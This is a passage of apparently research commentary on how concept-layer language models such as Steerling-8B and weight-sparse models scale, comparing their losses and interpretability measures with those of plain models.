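They conclude that the concept layer causes a small, fixed shift in scaling rather than a growing penalty. But on these curves the penalty shrinks. As computation increases a thousandfold, the concept models' loss falls by an additional 7% in the first row and 12% in the second, relative to the plain models.

This trend is unlikely to continue at the same rate. The list of concepts has a fixed size, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with ten million and only 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues think this overhead holds back the smallest models and makes the curves too steep. Extending the simple curve to Steerling-8B predicts a loss of 2.25, and a curve that levels off predicts 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72. The experiments therefore show no sign of a growing cost among small models, but the cost at eight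 billion parameters remains uncertain without an otherwise identical model that lacks the concept layer.

Their measures of interpretability also improved with scale. For example, larger models identified concepts more accurately, and more of their output came through the concept parts. But training directly encourages most of these properties, and none of the measures tests whether a person understands the model better.

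Weight-sparse models show a similar pattern over a smaller range. When Gao and colleagues widened the network but kept the same number of nonzero weights, the loss and the size of the circuits fell. But they had not found a way to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect the extra computation to prevent this method from ever producing a frontier model.
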